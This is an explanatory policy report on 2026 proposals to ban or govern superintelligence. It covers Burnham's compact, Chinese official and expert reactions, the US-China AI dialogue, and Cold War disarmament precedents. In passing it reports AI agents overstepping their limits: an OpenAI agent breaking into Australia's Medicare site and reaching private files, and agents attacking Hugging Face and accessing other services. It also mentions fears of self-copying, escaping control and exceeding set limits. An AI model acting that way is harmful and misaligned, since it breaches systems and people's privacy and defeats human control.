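The Commons listed the bill's second reading, the debate on its general principles, for 13 November. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but gives the bill no guaranteed time afterwards. Such bills are usually listed on a Friday, behind others with priority. If the House has not reached a bill by the end of the sitting, a single MP can block it by calling "object". Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them, and this one also lacked the government's support.

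On 30 November Burnham set out a plan of his own before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He warned that AI systems might soon build their successors with little or no human involvement, and called for governments to agree on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants the G20 to adopt a Manchester Compact on AI under British leadership. It would contain four guardrails:

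- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and intervene;
- developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks;
- AI should serve the public good, with criminals and other bad actors unable to obtain it.

Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

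His evidence came from a letter in which the institute's staff told him that AI abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them, though the staff remained highly uncertain. They added that there was "no reliable evidence" that present safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

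Burnham therefore now shares much of Sobel's diagnosis. The danger he described on 30 November is the one that ControlAI's draft calls an accelerant and would punish with prison. The two disagree about what to do while nobody knows how to keep such systems under control. Sobel would forbid anyone to build them. Burnham would let companies continue if independent experts could check their work, but his four guardrails leave open what should happen if the experts conclude that nobody can make a system safe. If governments took the first guardrail literally, they would have to stop development at that point, which is close to a ban that lifts once a condition is met, but nothing in the plan commits them to doing so.

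Burnham's timetable is also slow for a danger he calls urgent. G20 leaders would sign the compact in November 2027, and he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. The AI Security Institute was due to publish proposals for international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami. Any compact would need American agreement. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's warning with Trump's statement in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

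### Red lines and the United Nations

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an earlier international appeal, sought prohibitions that governments could agree on without first agreeing about superintelligence. More than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations launched it in September 2025. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that would be forbidden everywhere, with strong enforcement. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the call to the United Nations General Assembly.

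The signatories left the list of red lines to governments and offered examples, such as putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, or letting systems copy themselves without permission. This made the call easier to sign than a ban on superintelligence. A government could accept a red line on nuclear command without giving up anything it wanted, and many could accept rules on self-copying without believing that superintelligence is possible. But a company could respect every example and still build a superintelligence. Red lines against systems that can improve themselves or escape control would come closer to a ban, but fewer governments would probably accept them.

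When leaders returned to New York in September 2026, Trump spoke against international controls on AI, while two American chief executives warned of its dangers. Sam Altman told the Security Council that AI could bring either "a new renaissance" or an industrial revolution of "upheaval and disarray". In a separate briefing, Dario Amodei said that AI could endanger all of humanity if people managed it badly, Global News reported. Both described the danger as something to manage, so a government could accept their warnings and still keep building.

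In Britain and the United States, legislators outside the government asked for a ban. Sobel, the signatories of the letter to Burnham, Sanders and Casar can ask for renunciation but cannot promise it. Canadian lawmakers also began a campaign in 2026. Burnham, who heads a government, asked for coordination, and Trump agreed only to a dialogue and an incident channel with China. For foreign governments, a prime minister's request for common standards is better evidence of what his country might sign than a legislator's request for a ban, which is evidence that some politicians are afraid.

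### What a smaller state gives up

Most small states could not build superintelligence anyway, so renouncing it shows little about their aims. This hardly matters, because officials in Washington and Beijing are unlikely to worry that New Zealand will build it. If New Zealand appealed to other governments to renounce superintelligence, their officials would mainly ask whether it had good evidence of danger and whether it was helping one side.

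On both questions, a government can benefit from having no AI laboratory of its own. It has less reason to play down the risk, and no laboratory that needs time to catch up. It may also be harmed by other countries' mistakes. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called it "obviously unacceptable" that an OpenAI agent had broken into the website of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and reached private files there, according to Global News. Australia could ask for limits on such systems without anyone suspecting it of trying to overtake OpenAI.

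Smaller powers that are neutral between the United States and China still have their own interest in a ban, however. If superintelligence would make its owner far more powerful, a worldwide ban would help every country that cannot build one. An American official could suspect that smaller states, which have nothing to give up, are appealing for a ban to keep the strong from getting stronger. That suspicion did not prevent earlier agreements. Ireland had no nuclear weapons when it sponsored the 1961 United Nations resolution that prepared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the nuclear powers later signed because the treaty also suited them.

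Britain is harder to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a ban would lose Britain jobs, tax revenue and influence, and it would also restrict the armed forces. A British renunciation would therefore be more informative than one from New Zealand. But an American company owns DeepMind and could move the work, so Britain might accept these losses while the race continued almost unchanged. Critics at home would call the ban naive. Chinese analysts would see an American ally that shares intelligence with Washington, and might suspect that Britain was making the request on America's behalf.

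Some smaller states could do more than promise not to build superintelligence. The Netherlands, for example, could stop ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to any country without a ban. Accepting the loss of billions in sales would show that the Dutch government took the danger seriously, and the restriction would directly slow everyone's research. Unlike a declaration alone, it would also invite retaliation from both great powers.

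Britain's own asset is expertise. The Associated Press puts the annual budget of the AI Security Institute's American counterpart at about $10 million, an eighth of the British institute's. A state that could test advanced models competently and that neither great power controlled might be useful as an inspector. China would probably reject Britain because of its membership in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Singapore has an AI safety institute and close ties to both the United States and China, so it would be easier for them to accept, but its inspectors would need access to models that American and Chinese companies have so far kept to themselves.

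## How Beijing has read Western calls to stop

Campaigners for a worldwide ban on superintelligence need China to join it, and opponents of a unilateral ban usually cite China as their reason. No Western government is known to have made Beijing an offer to renounce superintelligence, so Chinese officials have never had to accept, reject or exploit one. They have reacted to weaker appeals from Western companies and private citizens, especially *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published on 12 September 2026.

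Chinese reactions to the other appeals are harder to trace. China's contribution to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence was mainly a few signatures. No official reply to the 2023 pause letter or to the American and British bills is widely known. That proves little, because ministries mostly comment on what reporters ask them, and few foreigners follow their daily briefings.

Speakers in China also differ in authority. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson states government policy, while an editorial in a state newspaper shows what the authorities are willing to let people read. Scholars and scientists have more freedom, though several of them advise the government. Company staff usually speak for themselves. All of them publish under censorship, so some opinions may be missing because they are forbidden.

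### What Guo Jiakun was answering

Amodei made two requests that a Chinese reader could hardly separate. He asked for slower AI development and wrote that a global slowdown "will require cooperation with China". He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"* adds that he feared AI could let the Chinese Communist Party dominate democracies militarily, and that he wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible.

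On 14 September a reporter asked about the essay at the Foreign Ministry's press conference. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. He said all parties should work together on AI.

The Korea Times does not quote the question, so the reporter may have been asking about either the slowdown or China. Guo's answer fits the remarks about China better, because confrontation and vicious competition describe a contest between states, and Guo said nothing about how fast companies should build AI. "Fearmongering" could refer either to the supposed danger of a Chinese lead or to Amodei's prediction that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

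Guo's reply is therefore good evidence that Beijing resents proposals to hold China back, but weak evidence of its views on a slowdown. It is not evidence of Beijing's views on renouncing superintelligence, which Amodei had not proposed. Guo also spoke ten days before Xi Jinping was due to meet Donald Trump in Washington, when a vague answer about cooperation would have left Xi free to negotiate.

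### Chips, hostile forces and human control

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI in the state journal China Cyberspace the same weekend as Amodei's essay. He accused hostile forces of using AI to wage a propaganda war on China and influence how its people think, which he called a direct threat to the political system. He named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new cybersecurity threats. He also accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

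Chen's article bears on how Beijing would judge an American halt, although the timing means he was almost certainly not replying to Amodei. If Chinese security officials see American models as weapons already in use, a halt that left those models running would remove little of the threat. The same fear gives China a reason to build strong models of its own.

The clearest official accusation of bad faith concerns chips. On 1 December, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry responded to an American warning about the risks of investing in China. The spokesperson said Washington had written rules on advanced semiconductors and remote access to foreign computing power to try to suppress Chinese AI, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN (*美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政*). The spokesperson added that such measures departed from what the two presidents had agreed.

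The timing of the American rules helped the ministry's case. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Commerce Department moved on 16 November to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi met three days later. The ministry was not discussing a ban on superintelligence, but the sponsors of the American bill and Amodei all combine restraint at home with controls on what China can buy. Chinese officials already have a settled explanation for those controls.

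Supporters of a ban could quote some of Xi's own statements. At a conference in July he said that AI should always remain under human control. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, the state news agency Xinhua reported, he said that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reproduces Xinhua's wording.

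Taken literally, that principle would forbid building a superintelligence that nobody knew how to control. Andy Burnham endorsed almost the same principle in November while declining to support a ban, so it appeals to leaders who intend to keep building. Xi has not paired it with any limits on training. He may also mean something different by "control" than Western safety researchers do. Chen's article suggests that Beijing worries at least as much about people using AI against the party as about AI escaping everyone's control.

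In July Xi also said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He offered to help developing countries build up their AI, encouraged open-source models, and warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices. A ban that applied to everyone would fit this position, at least on paper, but a slowdown that left American companies in front would not. Xi was also appealing to poorer countries for support, which gave him a reason to stress sharing over restraint.

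### The charge of containment

The state-run Global Times went further than the Foreign Ministry. Its 13 September editorial called Amodei's essay a veiled attempt to contain China, describing it as "packed with containment provisions" and as a Cold War playbook for AI.

Of these reactions, the editorial comes closest to arguing that a halt would freeze an American lead. The argument has force. If the nearest Chinese company is six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimated in their draft treaty, and everyone halves the pace of development, that company will need a year to reach the level the American leader had when the slowdown began. If everyone stops, it never will. If chip controls slow Chinese companies more than the agreement slows American ones, the gap in ability will also grow.

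Amodei could answer this calculation by saying that an equal slowdown would leave the gap in ability unchanged and make China safer from an American accident. He could not easily defend the chip controls to a Chinese reader, because he justified them by the need to stay ahead. A Western government that wanted Beijing to take a renunciation seriously would do well to leave that justification out.

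Not all Chinese state media are hostile to working with Washington. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, spoke to a former OpenAI engineer, people close to the Chinese negotiators and Jerry McNerney, a Californian state senator. It concluded in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November AI dialogue will discuss") that the prospects for cooperation had improved over the previous few months. McNerney suggested that California could move first, since Washington might be slow. The post supports shared rules on dangerous AI but never raises the possibility of not building it.

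### Chinese scientists and scholars disagree

Senior Chinese experts responded more directly to the question of how fast to develop AI on 2 December, at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Amodei and Sam Altman had both published essays on 30 November, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Amodei now proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

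Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, rejected a slowdown. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that "development is paramount" and that China should not hold it back "simply because of one concern or another". But he would accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

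That exception is wider than it looks. If Gao's two categories became law, they might stop some of the same projects as the American bill's warning signs or the British draft's ban on automated AI research, and a negotiator could start from them without using the word "ban". Much would depend on who decided whether a system *could* rewrite its goals, because a laboratory eager to continue would say that its own system could not.

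Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to both the appeal and the people making it. He said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. He called AI an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He compared it with civil aviation, which keeps innovating under strict safety rules, and wanted the law to require companies to report incidents.

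Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and change the next aircraft. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would allow no second attempt, so the comparison with aviation assumes they are wrong on this point. Gong's trust in market forces is also open to challenge, because the companies blame competition for their speed. His case for mandatory reporting is stronger. OpenAI disclosed only later that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had also accessed other services, and a legal deadline might have brought that out sooner.

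Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University dean who moderated the discussion, took the danger more seriously than either of them. He warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. He also believes recursive self-improvement has already begun. His warning weakens Gao's proposal, since nobody can restrict a system for exceeding its limits if its developers find out only afterwards.

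Other Chinese scientists have publicly backed a ban, among them Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, who signed the 2025 Statement. Beijing apparently tolerates their public disagreement with Gao, since both he and Yao have roles close to the state. It is not known how many of their colleagues agree with Gao or with Yao.

### A DeepSeek engineer joins the race he dislikes

Company staff in China rarely discuss stopping. One exception is Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who wrote a personal blog post on 13 September that spread widely. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels, the small routines that make calculations run fast on a particular chip, and expects AI to match his work within six months to a year. He keeps going because other companies would end his career anyway if he slowed his own company down. When everyone is so intent on destroying themselves,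 he writes, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

Katzke and Futerman describe states in the same position, which race only because they fear that others will. Liu might welcome a halt that bound everyone, though he does not say so. His fears differ from those of Western campaigners. He worries that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves, leaving everyone else with weak systems, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He thinks the strongest AI should be open and cheap.

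Amodei's proposal would do nothing about that worry, because slower development leaves the most advanced models with the companies that have them now. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would prevent the extreme case that Liu fears, but it would probably also end the release of ever stronger open models, which he sees as the remedy.

Liu spoke for himself, not for DeepSeek. He broke off one passage on communism, saying the rest might not get past the censors. Such censorship can limit how much anyone learns from Chinese posts on the subject.

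### Bad faith, exaggeration or real concern

The next table sorts the speakers by what their words imply about Western appeals for restraint.

| Kind of speaker | Who | Position | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Guo Jiakun, Foreign Ministry | Fearmongering and confrontation damage AI governance | A ploy, if he meant the passages on China |
| Official | Commerce Ministry | American chip rules are meant to suppress Chinese AI | A ploy, though the ministry was discussing trade |
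| State media | Global Times | Talk of safety hides containment | A ploy |
| Scholar | Gong Ke | People with vested interests should not set the pace | A ploy, and an exaggerated danger |
| Scientist | Gao Wen | Restrict only systems that exceed or rewrite their goals | Mistaken about the remedy |
| Scientist | Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin | Signed the 2025 Statement | Sincere and justified |
| Company staff | Liu Shengyu, DeepSeek | Does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI with advanced AI | Self-interested |
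| Company head | Peng Zhang, Z.ai | Signed the 2025 Statement | Sincere and justified |

Most of the hostile replies express suspicion of the messenger. That was reasonable in Amodei's case, because he runs a company that is ahead and asked Washington to keep it ahead. The suspicion would apply less to an appeal from the signatories of the 2025 Statement, many of whom sell no AI, or from a government that had already stopped its own companies, though Beijing has not had to respond to such a government.

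None of these speakers called an American halt naive, the reaction Western critics most often predict. But a government that hoped to overtake a rival during a halt would praise the halt and keep building, so outsiders can infer almost nothing from the lack of such remarks.

Western forecasts are no substitute for China's own answer, which it has not given. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Peter Salib predicts that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second. Both may be right. Even the public statements in the table may be bargaining positions or intended for listeners at home. A private Chinese response to a specific text, such as a limit of 10^24 FLOP with inspectors on both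 sides, would be better evidence than the forecasts and public statements.

### One dialogue with two names

The main official channel through which Beijing could respond to these calls opened in September 2026. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held a first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of trade talks in New York, the Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September (CCTV News, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due in November.

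The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the talks Trump and Xi agreed to hold the China-US AI Dialogue, for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits. The White House called them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). American officials said the two leaders had also agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese account still used "AI". The Chinese news site ifeng put the American term in quotation marks when it reported Bessent's remarks on the November talks in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

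The dialogue's American name therefore does not mean that the two governments were discussing machines far beyond human ability. When Bessent later said that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", he meant ordinary military AI. Under the usual meaning of superintelligence, he would have been assuming that both armies would have one. If an American president ever offered to renounce superintelligence, his diplomats would first have to explain that they no longer meant the AI already used in chatbots.

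Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, an offer to relax chip controls in return for a matching ban could at least reach officials able to negotiate it. Bessent and He can exchange concessions on chips and tariffs, which arms-control officials usually cannot. But they would also have to divide their time between AI and issues such as soybeans and tariffs, and a quarrel over trade could stop the safety talks.

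### The agenda and what followed

No published agenda for the dialogue included a ban on superintelligence, or a pause. Yuyuan Tantian listed three subjects for November:

- common grades of AI risk, so that both governments mean the same thing by a major risk or a serious loss of control;
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report;
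- a wider discussion that gives China a full part and lets more countries be heard.

Bessent's list on 10 November was similar. He wanted to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in command, and build a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In a commentary on the talks, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments also discuss what developers must do before they release a system. All of these proposals assume that companies will keep building advanced models.

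Some of the work would still be useful for a ban. The American and British bills define superintelligence differently, and China has no published definition that matches either. If two governments agreed on what counts as a serious loss of control, they would have a starting point for defining what to forbid. Each would also learn whether the other reported its accidents honestly, which would help it judge a later promise.

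Progress was slow. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

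No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, and American officials have not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation, as Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. If the two governments describe an oral understanding differently within days, a much more demanding promise about superintelligence would need a common text from the start.

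Trump gave mixed accounts of what he wanted. He told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he afterwards said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and that he announced joint guardrails without describing them. Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay at the frontier because Chinese models were dangerous. Chen's complaint about Claude is nearly the same argument from the Chinese side, and each man gives his own country a reason to continue.

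*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper article on UDN, reported that the two sides had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place. In early December the South China Morning Post described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as uncertain, and reported that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke urged the two governments to put the channel into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident.

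Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so tariffs will probably take up most of their time.

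## Two earlier renunciations and how rivals read them

China has never had to respond to a formal American offer to give up superintelligence, but the Soviet Union had to respond to American offers to give up atomic bombs in 1946 and biological weapons in 1969. Archives, defectors and former weapons scientists have since revealed much of what Soviet officials thought of those offers and what they did next.

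### Control first or prohibition first

In the summer of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had about nine. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, had argued in September 1944 that the American lead would last no more than three or four years. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought only an international agreement against secret research and surprise attack could bring security. Their thinking shaped a government report of March 1946, written mainly by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, which became the American proposal. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented it to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June.

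The Baruch Plan would have created an international Atomic Development Authority to own or manage the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, from uranium mines to reactors, and to license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Baruch thought fear of the bomb would not be enough to prevent its use, because terror "has never stopped man from employing" weapons (Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946)). The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system was working.

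Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, offered a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) based on atomic energy. Its members would promise never to use atomic weapons, stop making them and destroy all stocks within three months. Within six months they would pass laws with severe penalties for violations, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. A committee would work on controls in the meantime. The two plans contained many of the same elements in a different order:

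| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's convention |
|---|---|---|
| First | An international authority takes over mines and plants, and inspectors start work | Every state bans the bomb and destroys its stocks |
| Later | The United States stops making bombs and gives up its stock | A committee works out controls |
| Who can block punishment | Nobody | Any permanent member of the Security Council |
| Who takes the first risk | The Soviet Union | The United States |

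Soviet officials saw the order of steps in Baruch's plan as a way to make the American monopoly permanent. Foreign inspectors would learn where Soviet uranium and factories were while the United States still had bombs to drop on them. Soviet research would come under outside control before Soviet scientists had learned to make a bomb, and the Americans would keep their knowledge whatever happened. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which tells the story from the Soviet side, adds that a majority of states would run the authority and that the majority "clearly belonged to the United States". The voting supported this claim. On 30 December the commission approved the essentials of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining, according to an American summary in an archive run by ICAAD, an advocacy group. American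 weapons tests did not help either. Gromyko rejected the plan on 24 July, between two atomic tests the US Navy held at Bikini Atoll that month.

American officials objected that under Gromyko's sequence their country would lose its bombs within three months and then depend on the word of a closed dictatorship with a much larger army in Europe. Gromyko pointed to poison gas as a weapon that states had already outlawed. According to a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, he asked why countries would need to stockpile bombs if everyone agreed to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. His critics used the gas example against him. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946), states had kept large stocks of gas before and during the war despite the ban, and "mere prohibition" of the bomb would probably work no better.

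Over the next few years the Soviet government made some concessions to its critics. In June 1947 it accepted regular inspection of declared plants, and in 1948 it suggested that a ban and a control agreement could take effect together, but it kept the veto. In late 1949 a speaker in the United Nations General Assembly was still complaining that the Soviet proposal was a promise with no effective means of enforcement. By then the argument mattered much less, because the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and close to when Bush and Conant had predicted.

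The Americans were largely right to suspect a ploy, since the Soviet Union was working on a bomb at full speed while Gromyko proposed to ban it. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Gromyko's offer also required little sacrifice from his government, which had no bombs to destroy.

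We can't be sure whether the Soviet suspicion was right, because the United States never reached the stage where it had to give up its bombs. President Harry Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that America should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm. That fits the plan as Baruch presented it, but it also shows how easily Washington could have found a reason to delay the last step. By 1950 the American stock had grown to about 300 bombs. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the Baruch Plan revolutionary, and it was a much bigger offer than Gromyko's. But when a country offers to disarm only at the end of a process, its rival has very little early evidence that it will do so.

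Negotiators over superintelligence would face the same dispute over whether inspection or renunciation comes first, probably with China in the Soviet position. The leading country will want inspectors in place before it gives anything up, and the trailing country will fear that inspection will lock in the gap. Scher and colleagues try to avoid this in their draft treaty by applying the same limits to both at once.

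### The Stockholm Appeal

In March 1950 a committee of the World Peace Congress, an international movement with strong communist support, met in Stockholm and launched a petition for a ban on atomic weapons, enforced by strict international control. The short text declared that the first government to use an atomic weapon against any country would commit a crime against humanity, and that the world should treat it as a war criminal. The committee's chairman was Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and a communist, who ran France's atomic energy commission until the French government dismissed him in April.

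The organisers claimed more than 273 million signatures by the end of the year, and some later claims came close to 500 million. About 115 million were from the Soviet Union, nearly every adult in the country. Outsiders could not check these totals. A Soviet citizen who refused to sign would have had to explain why, so the Soviet signatures show only that the state had organised the campaign well.

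Western governments had good reasons to call the appeal Soviet propaganda. Its clause on first use would have hurt them far more than the Soviet Union. The United States and its allies relied on the threat of atomic weapons to deter a Soviet army that outnumbered theirs, while the Soviet Union could promise not to use the bomb first and still have the larger army. The petition did not mention tanks or infantry. It also called for strict control without saying whether control had to work before countries gave up their bombs, the question that had divided the commission for four years. In June 1950, while volunteers were still collecting signatures, communist North Korea invaded the South with Soviet weapons. In July, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, dismissed the petition as a propaganda trick.

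That judgement was right about the sponsors, since the Soviet government kept building bombs throughout the campaign and tested two more in 1951. It was much less fair to people in France, Italy and elsewhere who signed because they had just lived through one war and feared a worse one. Many of them were not communists. In the United States, signing could lose people their jobs. The government prosecuted the black scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, then in his eighties, because his Peace Information Center had circulated the petition without registering as the agent of a foreign organisation. A judge threw out the case in November 1951. Because Americans took a risk by signing, their signatures were better evidence of sincere fear than Soviet ones.

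The petition attached no condition to the ban and required no sacrifice from its Soviet sponsors, so foreign governments could judge it only by who was behind it. The Global Times judged Amodei's essay in much the same way. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is harder to dismiss on these grounds because no government organised it, but a future petition could easily lose that advantage if a state adopted it as its cause.

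### Nixon's decision of November 1969

Bill Joy cited the United States' decision to end its biological weapons programme as an example of a country wisely giving up a weapon unilaterally. President Richard Nixon announced the decision on 25 November 1969. By then, after 25 years of effort, the US Army had a working arsenal. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* lists the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, three microbes meant to incapacitate people without killing most of them, and two toxins. The army had loaded these into small bombs and spray tanks and kept them in refrigerated bunkers at Pine Bluff, Arkansas.

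The decision followed a National Security Council review that took about six months and involved every government agency concerned. Congress and the public had been putting pressure on officials, partly because a nerve-gas test in Utah in 1968 had apparently killed thousands of sheep, and partly because of the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The review found no compelling military advantage in biological weapons. They work slowly, depend on the weather and can spread to the attacker's own troops. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, warned about proliferation in a memorandum to his former colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. He argued that an American programme would pioneer methods that would leak out and that other states could copy, as The New York Review of Books' *Science without conscience is the death of the soul* recounts. Joy later made the same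 argument.

Nixon therefore gave up weapons that his advisers thought the country hardly needed. He kept defensive research, such as work on vaccines, and he kept chemical weapons, promising only not to use them first. Most importantly, he kept thousands of nuclear weapons, and he reportedly told the speechwriter William Safire that he would answer a germ attack with them. An aggressive United States with the same nuclear arsenal might have made the same choice, so Soviet analysts could learn little about American aims from the decision alone.

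Nixon's renunciation did not depend on other countries doing the same. He did want "necessary safeguards" added to the treaty Britain had proposed, which would ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones, though he supported its aims, according to the text in the Meselson Archive.

The announcement did not make clear whether the ban covered toxins, which are poisons that living things make. Botulinum toxin comes from a bacterium but is not alive and cannot spread from person to person, so the army could argue that it was a chemical weapon and keep it. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to all toxins, including any that chemists could synthesise without an organism. A government that renounced superintelligence would face similar arguments about what its definition covered. Rivals could learn something about its intentions from how it settled them, because a state looking for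 a loophole in 1970 would have left toxins out of the ban.

American officials destroyed the stocks in 1971 and 1972, according to CISSM's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a summary from a research centre at the University of Maryland. American and foreign journalists watched. But in 1975 a Senate investigation found that Central Intelligence Agency staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against Nixon's order. This was far too little for a war but enough to kill thousands of people, and a Soviet official could reasonably have asked what else Washington had missed.

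Britain had also given up its own programme by the time it proposed a treaty against biological weapons, according to CISSM.

### A convention without inspectors

The Soviet Union at first opposed the British proposal to deal with biological weapons separately, but changed its position in 1971. The two superpowers then negotiated the final wording of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972. According to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* in Issues in Science and Technology, its members promise not to develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes.

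That wording makes cheating hard to prove. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb, so an inspector would often have to judge what the owner meant to do with the product. But the convention provides for no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can only ask the Security Council to investigate, and the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself. In 1946 Baruch had refused any deal that preserved the veto, but his successors accepted one in 1972, presumably because the United States had already destroyed or was destroying its own weapons and thought it had little more to lose.

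Nixon's "necessary safeguards" had more or less disappeared. The United States treated the Soviet signature as a step towards better relations, and that reading proved badly wrong.

### The Soviet programme grows

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016), the work was going so poorly by the late 1960s that some commanders considered ending it. Many of them thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet genetics was also far behind, because Stalin and Khrushchev had for decades backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected the modern theory of inheritance.

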